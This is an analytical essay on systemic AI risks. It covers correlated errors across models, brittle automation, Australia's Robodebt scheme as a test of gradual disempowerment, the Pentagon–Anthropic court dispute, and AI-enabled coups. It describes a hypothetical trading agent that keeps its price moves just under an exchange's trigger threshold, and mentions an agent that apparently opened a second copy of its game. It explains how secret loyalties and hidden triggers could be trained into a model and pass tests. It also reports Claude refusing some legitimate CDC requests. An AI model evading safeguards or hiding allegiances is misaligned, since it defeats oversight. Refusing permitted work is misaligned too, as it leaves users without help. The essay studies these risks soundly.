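Buying from different AI companies might not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged. The paper concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

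The cost of correlation can be expressed as the number of fully independent forecasters that a group is worth. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent models, and ten are worth only 1.3. For people, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, ten people are worth about 3.6 independent forecasters.

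This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation between their errors is unavoidable. The human range comes from earlier research, which may have used more predictable questions. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time by chance. The paper found substantially more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and between models that were more accurate. Some of the agreement among accurate models may be harmless, because certain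 wrong answers are closer to the truth. But if better models converge on the same mistakes, diversity will shrink as every company buys the best model available.

Several large organisations had technology failures in November 2026, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link or an attack. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI tools have found, and hasty repairs can cause new faults. This is a plausible shared pressure, but it is not evidence that one cause brought down all these systems.

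### Pauses, limits and second opinions

Someone who favours crystallized AI can reply that brittle systems tend to fail visibly. In 2010, anyone watching the market knew within minutes that something was wrong, and a five-second pause in trading helped to end the fall. Ordinary engineering can also deal with failures like these. A minimum price in the fund's program would have stopped it from selling into a collapse, and after 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

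An adaptable agent might not need such a limit. If a fund told it to sell 75,000 contracts, it could notice that buyers were disappearing and wait. But if it cared only about completing the sale, it could also work out that the exchange intervenes when the price moves six points, and never move the price more than five points at a time. The safeguard would never trigger, and the exchange might not know there was a problem. This example is hypothetical, but the agent that apparently opened a second copy of its ARC-AGI-3 game did something similar.

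The reply is convincing about failures that set off an alarm or cause a sudden crash, but less so about failures that are hard to notice. A warning system that misses a real launch gives no alert, and a program can give slightly wrong answers for months without any sudden change that would reveal the problem. Pauses also protect only the systems that have them, and in the flash crash, shares not covered by a pause kept falling.

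A pause also does not help unless someone uses it to reach a different conclusion. The E-mini recovered because enough traders decided the price was too low. If they had all been using copies of one model that had misjudged the situation, it could have given them the same wrong answer five seconds later.

Nuclear warning has also depended on independent evidence. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms. In three of them, officers decided not to respond after space-based sensors showed no sign of a massive attack. In the fourth, in 1983, the satellites were at fault and other evidence had to correct them, but Petrov could look at the picture himself. An AI that combined radar, satellite images and intelligence reports into a single assessment could remove this independent check, even if every sensor still worked. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false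 alarms* (2023) warns that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

Brittle automation would be most likely to cause a disaster if many organisations relied on the same model, its mistakes spread faster than people could respond, and nobody was left who could do the work by hand. The flash crash met only the second condition fully. An electricity network could meet all three if its operators bought the same AI and let their control-room staff lose their skills, as may already be happening to remote helpers and doctors. In a heatwave, every copy of the AI might disconnect its region to protect equipment, which would push the load onto neighbouring regions. Staff would then have to restart the network without having practised.

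Slack is the most general protection against such a disaster, but it has serious drawbacks, and people may remove it when the risk seems remote or a rival moves faster. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response when reliable data show that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig notes that this may be a bluff to make attackers less certain, and that the old procedures, which require waiting for explosions, may still be in place. But if Russia did move to launching on warning, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous.

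## Australia's Robodebt and gradual disempowerment

Automation could also do harm over many years without a recognisable accident like the market crash of 6 May 2010, if institutions stop needing people and then gradually stop serving them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think the process could permanently end human influence, and perhaps lead to extinction, even if every AI system does what its designers intend.

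Robodebt, a welfare programme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, is a small historical test of part of the argument. Its software compared two sets of records and did some division, so it had no fluid intelligence.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, and ask what keeps them doing so. People control these systems explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit control because institutions rely on human work and judgment. A clerk, for instance, can apply a rule with some common sense. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

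In the economy, implicit control works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI does the work, that income no longer goes to workers, and what households want has less effect on what the economy produces.

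Ideas and customs have also depended on people to spread them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with their community, which limits how harmful it can become. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material could keep spreading such a belief without human followers.

States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so has less reason to listen to its people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less to gain from educating its citizens or giving them a say. Some writers call this problem the "intelligence curse".

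Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. A government could redistribute the money, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Organisations that insist on human judgment may also lose to competitors that don't. Workers who expect automation also have less reason to learn the skills it will replace, which makes the automation more necessary.

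*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a shorter version of the chain, in which institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and so delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work, and eventually the ability to challenge how AI does it. This is a theory of how the process might go, and its "Post-AGI" setting assumes far more capable AI than the conditional claim does.

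### Which steps need agents

Kulveit and colleagues do not sort the steps of their argument by the kind of AI each requires, but any step that requires fluid intelligence would not apply to automation without it.

| Step in the argument | Least capable AI that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Officials stop using discretion in individual cases | A fixed set of rules |
| AI produces most news and entertainment | Services that do one job and stop |
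| Wages shrink as a share of the economy | Cheap services that cover most existing jobs |
| The state comes to live on taxes from AI profits | The same services, once they earn most of the income |
| People can't move into new kinds of work | AI that learns new jobs about as fast as people do |
| AI systems control investment and spend money for their own purposes | Agents |
| Culture develops among AI systems with little human involvement | Agents |

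The step about new kinds of work is the main obstacle to full disempowerment through crystallized skill alone. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves somebody to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could make that decision too. In their simple model, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If AI could take over a new task only after people had done it for some time, the period of rising wages might last much longer.

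Removing officials' discretion, by contrast, takes hardly any technology, as Robodebt showed.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which administered the payments, had for years compared the income that recipients declared with the yearly totals that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, so the department treated it as a reason to investigate. Its compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

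The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later investigated what replaced this procedure. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff. It asked recipients to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or agreed that the yearly total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

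Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and properly claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so she earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 and nothing in the rest. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
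|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due if she had earned A$1,000 | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but thirteen false debts of A$450 come to A$5,850, and the 10% penalty that the department added would bring the demand to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but the department applied it to people on benefits, who often need them because their earnings are irregular. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, notes on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission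 described the software as a set of rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

The department also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, its officers had to establish that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it didn't, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond.

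From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

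### The warnings and the end of the scheme

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. A summary of the commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, shows how often people raised it.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In the department's own analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount | The department continued to develop the scheme |
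| 2014–15 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal that went to cabinet |
| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the head of the department that the process was unreliable | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
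| December 2016 – January 2017 | Newspapers and social media reported many false debts, and a young man's suicide | Ministers defended the scheme |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it |

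By July 2017, the department's minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. But officials misled him, and he reported that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally deceived the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet. It did not find corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

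Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later announced it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. Recipients also brought a class action, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

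### What the case supports

Robodebt is good evidence that human discretion can be an unnoticed safeguard. The old procedure was slow, so officers had to concentrate on the strongest cases, and they could telephone an employer when the figures looked odd. The department probably saw the slow pace and the phone calls as inefficiencies, but they protected hundreds of thousands of people from false debts. Once the department removed these safeguards, the government could make unlawful demands faster than tribunals could correct them.

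Putting people back into the process was not enough to restore the safeguard. In 2017, the minister had the department add a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of debt calculations still involved averaging. An official who has to apply a bad rule protects people little more than a program that applies it. Taylor reported the problem but had no authority to stop it.

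The case is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. People chose the policy and hid its legal problems because ministers wanted the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years and officials were under pressure to deliver. No rival government forced Australia to automate, and the state still depended on its citizens in general. The commission also blamed politicians of both main parties for encouraging hostility towards people on welfare, which software had not caused.

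People also ended it. Journalists exposed the false debts within months of the full launch, but the scheme continued for almost three more years, until the court cases forced a change. Voters replaced the government in 2022, and the new one set up the royal commission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic means of restoring it, and excludes temporary delegation or an interruption of control. Robodebt falls well short of this definition.

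A more troubling detail is that benefit recipients are among the people a government depends on least, since many pay little income tax and have no work to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to treat citizens with less care once everyone is in that position. Robodebt is consistent with this prediction, but governments have mistreated poor people for many other reasons.

### Owners, voters and assistants

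The most obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI systems have human owners. If shareholders, pension funds and governments receive the income, they can decide how to spend it, and companies will still have human customers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich this way while having less and less say over what the economy does, which they call relative disempowerment. Owners who can't follow the decisions that AI makes on their behalf may control those decisions only in name, like the chief executive in Ngo's example.

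In an extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This seems to require either agents with their own budgets or owners who no longer care about other people. Crystallized services wouldn't bid for land unless somebody told them to.

Voters may also keep power without being economically useful. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work and draw state pensions, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy. Both examples suggest that laws, habits and elections can sustain popular control after the original reason for it has weakened. Defenders of the claim that participation may matter more than votes can reply that pensioners have working children and neighbours, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.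 Neither example shows what would happen in a country that needed nobody's work, and nobody has evidence that does, so the claim remains a conjecture.

A more hopeful objection is that AI assistants could help ordinary people challenge decisions like these. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, and appealing took knowledge and confidence that many recipients lacked. An assistant could have read the notice, spotted the income averaging, listed the payslips to look for and drafted the appeal. This would not have needed much fluid intelligence, because every recipient had nearly the same problem.

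Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because competition acts on whole institutions and continues even if each assistant serves its user faithfully. A department could also use AI to reject appeals as quickly as the assistants wrote them. In Australia, better appeals would have helped individuals, but the department was already ignoring the wider implications of tribunal rulings against averaging.

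AI assistants could also disempower their users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real-world use of language models. It does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself. But it suggests that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more productive but their work no longer reflects the person's values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

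Research on how delegation affects people is at an early stage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which flattering answers influenced people's decisions and reinforced their mistakes. It describes as an open question whether less practice leads to lasting loss of skill, and for which people and tasks. The Polish colonoscopy study found a decline, but it covered only the three months after AI was introduced. Expert opinion can't substitute for the missing evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, just one anonymous participant estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent entrenchment of particular values.

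People could keep their skills and still lose influence over institutions, so evidence about individuals would also not settle the larger question. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that influence more directly, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

The first premise of "Gradual Disempowerment", that institutions now serve people reasonably well, is also open to doubt. If they don't, there is less alignment to lose, and the people who would have to notice and resist the process may already be failing to do so. Robodebt's designers, lawyers and watchdogs were all human, and most of them let it continue. This makes the loss from automation look smaller, but it also makes existing institutions harder to trust to stop the process.

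### Slower, or harder to see?

Gradual disempowerment would probably be slower if machines had limited adaptability, because people would have to handle whatever the machines could not. Robodebt's designers expected nearly everything to happen online. The online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to handle enquiries, and the scheme never came close to its promised savings.

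People can keep their work and still lose influence, though. Suppose 1,000 officials decide a million cases a year, and an AI service takes over the 95% that look routine. Fifty officials can handle the other 50,000 at the old pace. Nobody looks at the 950,000 automated cases, so a systematic error there can last until outsiders complain loudly enough. Fifty officials would also have much less power than a thousand to obstruct an unjust policy, unless their skills were too rare for the government to replace them.

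The calculation also assumes that the service recognises exceptions. Robodebt treated people with irregular earnings as routine cases. This left recipients to sort out their own cases, unpaid, although they often did not know that anything was wrong.

Simple systems can also make gradual disempowerment harder to notice. A safety test for scheming, hidden goals or resistance to shutdown would have found none of these in Robodebt. A government could approve hundreds of similar services one at a time, each with a sensible purpose, without deciding to give up human judgment in general. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go undetected until people have ceded authority.

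Australia's reforms since Robodebt suggest that learning from a failure is hard. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules, plain-language explanations and a clear path to review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. But according to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), neither the framework nor the audit body had followed. The piece also described a newer assessment system in which people who appeal can only get another assessment, and the software then decides again.

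Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against averaging, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and might help with systemic harms, but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

Weak fluid intelligence seems likely to delay the economic part of gradual disempowerment much more than the administrative part. People would remain useful wherever work changes, but a government can remove discretion from millions of routine decisions with software from the last century. Weak fluid intelligence also makes disempowerment easier to reverse, as long as enough people can still do the work. The lawyers and tribunal members who opposed income averaging could read the legislation and work out a fortnight's income themselves. A government could now use one AI service to draft a debt scheme, another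 to check its legality and a third to hear the appeals. If all three ran on the same model and made the same mistake, a recipient with payslips that disproved the debt might have no person to review them.

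## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the concentration of power

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, but some people do want power over others, and an AI that carries out every order would help them get it. The safety case for crystallized AI is mostly about the AI's own goals, and it offers little protection against owners who want to use the AI for harm. In 2026 the US military and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over whether an AI company may limit the military's use of its models.

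### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the arrangement caused little trouble for a long time. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

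That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy scattered records about people could use AI to assemble them into a file on everyone.

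The Pentagon answered that the government decides how to use its weapons and software, within the law. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So in public, the two sides disagreed more about who should make the final decision on these uses than about the uses themselves.

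The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. But a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that raises such questions during a war.

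On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

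Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had just described Anthropic as a hostile party in the memo that justified the designation. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

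### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that alone can review actions under the other law, ruled two to one for the government.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) |
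|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot change or shut down a model the military already has | It shapes how each new version behaves |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
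| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Anthropic can only train a replacement model, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government's lawyers had backed away from the claim of a back door and argued instead that they could not trust the company. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the designation, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

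Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon can't keep using the same version of Claude forever, so it will always depend on Anthropic's next round of training.

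The findings about Claude are therefore compatible, because one concerns a model already in use and the other its successors. The courts disagree more sharply about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's best argument, that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and even gave it a large contract, then acted only when negotiations failed. This explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company, which Lin reasonably saw as a sign of punishment.

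Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would face the same choice between giving in to the Pentagon and being officially labeled a security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in suppliers' freedom to set terms, but its concern follows directly from the majority's reading. Under that reading, an openly stated contract limit can count as manipulation if the supplier can enforce it.

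On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The petition was still pending then, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

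### When rulers need people who can refuse

The dispute was about an old limit on power, which is that people can refuse to carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work, however. Before the 1989 massacre in Beijing, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the leadership replaced him and the army went in.

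Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how advanced AI could remove this limit. They describe three mechanisms, which could also work together:

- **Loyal workforces.** A head of state or company replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. The replacement can look like ordinary modernisation until that person gives an illegal order.
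- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who controls the training of an AI system gives it a hidden allegiance. It behaves normally in tests and acts for its real master when an opportunity comes. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons. They might get this advantage if AI research suddenly accelerates inside one company.

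A loyal workforce only has to obey. Secret loyalties need more fluid intelligence, at least if the system has to recognise an opportunity that its makers did not describe. A simple hidden trigger, such as one that makes a drone's software ignore one side's vehicles after a certain signal, would need very little. Exclusive access matters most when the AI can invent new plans and weapons, so weak fluid intelligence restricts it more than the other two.

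Replacing people also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person who has to know about it has a 1% chance of exposing it.

| People who have to know | Chance the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 50 | 61% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real plotters would fill the last ten places with their most loyal followers, which would improve their odds. AI systems leave records that could expose the plotters, but only if someone outside the group can read them.

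The Pentagon dispute illustrates how refusal changes when a few companies supply the work, though it was not a coup and nobody has shown that the government planned one. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it could refuse only in general and in advance, whereas a soldier can refuse an order after seeing what it involves. Anthropic was also easier to replace than an army. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Workers at AI companies may be among the few whose refusal still matters, unless the companies automate their jobs too.

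### The intelligence curse

A ruler who has seized power also needs money to keep it. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a state that lives on AI to one that lives on oil. According to the essays, powerful people invest in everyone else for two reasons: educated and healthy people produce more to tax or sell, and angry people can vote their leaders out or rebel. Income from oil or AI removes much of the first reason, and AI, unlike oil, would not run out.

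Countries that get similar shares of their state revenue from natural resources can distribute the wealth very differently. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway shares its wealth widely, while most Congolese people remain extremely poor. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, an advantage few countries have. This comparison suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter more than the size of the income.

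Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor autocracies around 1970, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources. By 2010 Oman had cut deaths among young children from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea had cut them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous public services like Oman's largely to the threat of revolt, which gave rulers a reason to buy support. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that threat because a state with good enough surveillance and automated weapons could stop a revolt early, in which case the curse and the coup would reinforce each other.

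Some of this might happen without adaptable AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay that the series grew out of, Drago expects the effect to begin once AI is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic work, and the outcome to be settled within one to five years of that point. A commenter on the series objected that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous in its own right, so job losses would be a secondary worry. That objection is strong if automation is complete, but a government might get half its revenue from crystallized services while people still handled the exceptions. It would need those people and would probably treat them well, but it would have less reason to care about everyone else.

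### Which parts of repression are routine?

Governments have to do many different things to seize and hold power, and some are much more repetitive than others.

| Task | What crystallized skill could do | What requires handling novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Read messages, match faces, combine records | Understanding new codes or methods of organising |
| Propaganda | Write a version for each audience and remove banned posts | Explaining an event that nobody expected |
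| Administration | Pay supporters and cut off opponents' benefits, permits and bank accounts | Coping with a shortage or disaster that the rules don't cover |
| Force | Guard buildings, patrol known routes, strike fixed targets | Fighting an enemy that changes tactics |
| Response to resistance | Detect gatherings that look like earlier ones | Dealing with defections and protests planned to surprise |

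Surveillance is the clearest case for crystallized skill. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people, and even more informers, to watch a population of 16 million. Suppose that an AI service reads 20,000 tokens of each person's messages and calls every day, at an invented price of $0.10 per million tokens. The daily cost is

16,000,000 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $32,000

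or about $12 million a year, which is roughly $130 for each Stasi employee. The service would need no goals and very little fresh thinking.

The service would also make mistakes, but these would bother a repressive government less than most customers. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an organiser in a population of 16 million, and the service correctly identifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 15,840 organisers and 159,840 other people. About nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent, so no fair court could rely on the list, but a dictator could dismiss everyone on it from their jobs. Brittleness usually limits the use of an automated system because the errors harm its owner, but here they would harm the people flagged.

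Force is harder to automate without fluid intelligence. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude could not yet use them reliably. A capable enemy will look for whatever confuses the machine. Unarmed civilians have fewer ways to confuse it, so a government that only needs to guard a palace and break up the usual crowds could manage with less adaptable machines than one fighting a war.

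Opponents can create novelty on purpose, for example by agreeing on a new code or by all staying home instead of gathering. A crystallized system would respond poorly until somebody retrained it. The regime would therefore need people who could improvise and who might refuse, but it would need far fewer than the Stasi did, and it could pay them and watch them closely.

Weak fluid intelligence thus seems more of an obstacle to seizing power than to holding it, because a coup happens once, in circumstances with few precedents and against people trying to stop it, whereas running a police state is largely routine. Crystallized AI would help those already in office more than outsiders, and they might never need an open coup. They could replace the staff of one department after another with AI until nobody in a position to object was left. The strongest models of late 2026 may already be adaptable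 enough to help with the harder tasks too, so a government that can buy them may not face this obstacle for long.

### Obedience or refusal

An AI can refuse its owner's order only if its training gave it some priority that outweighs the owner's wishes. People mainly worried about misaligned agents have a reason to remove any such priority, because a system that resists correction for good reasons might also resist it for bad ones. People mainly worried about dictators want to keep it, because a tool that never refuses will do nothing to stop its owner, even though it will not pursue aims of its own.

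One of the two dangers could lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the job and could hardly ask many people to supervise it. This applies much more to agents than to crystallized services, which would have no use for the power. With services alone, the trade-off is starker, because the owner gives up very little safety by making them obedient.

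One proposed compromise is an AI that serves its owner within the law. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, especially when working for a government. They worry about an AI "henchman" that is loyal to its principal and indifferent to the law. Human officials can face punishment for carrying out illegal orders, which gives them a reason to refuse. An AI has no career or freedom to lose, so its designers must build in the refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties.

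Some refusals are easy to train because the company can describe the forbidden task in advance. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological weapons, for instance. But even these rules can block legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Questions about dangerous diseases probably look much the same whether they come from a doctor or a terrorist. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

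Recognising a coup is much harder. Its leaders will usually call it a response to an emergency and produce documents that appear to authorise it. They can also divide the work so that each request looks ordinary by itself, with one service listing addresses, another scheduling vehicles and a third drafting a television announcement. A system could detect the plan only if it had information beyond its own task and could reason about an unfamiliar situation. The bounded services that reduce the danger from agents would therefore be poor at refusing to help with a coup.

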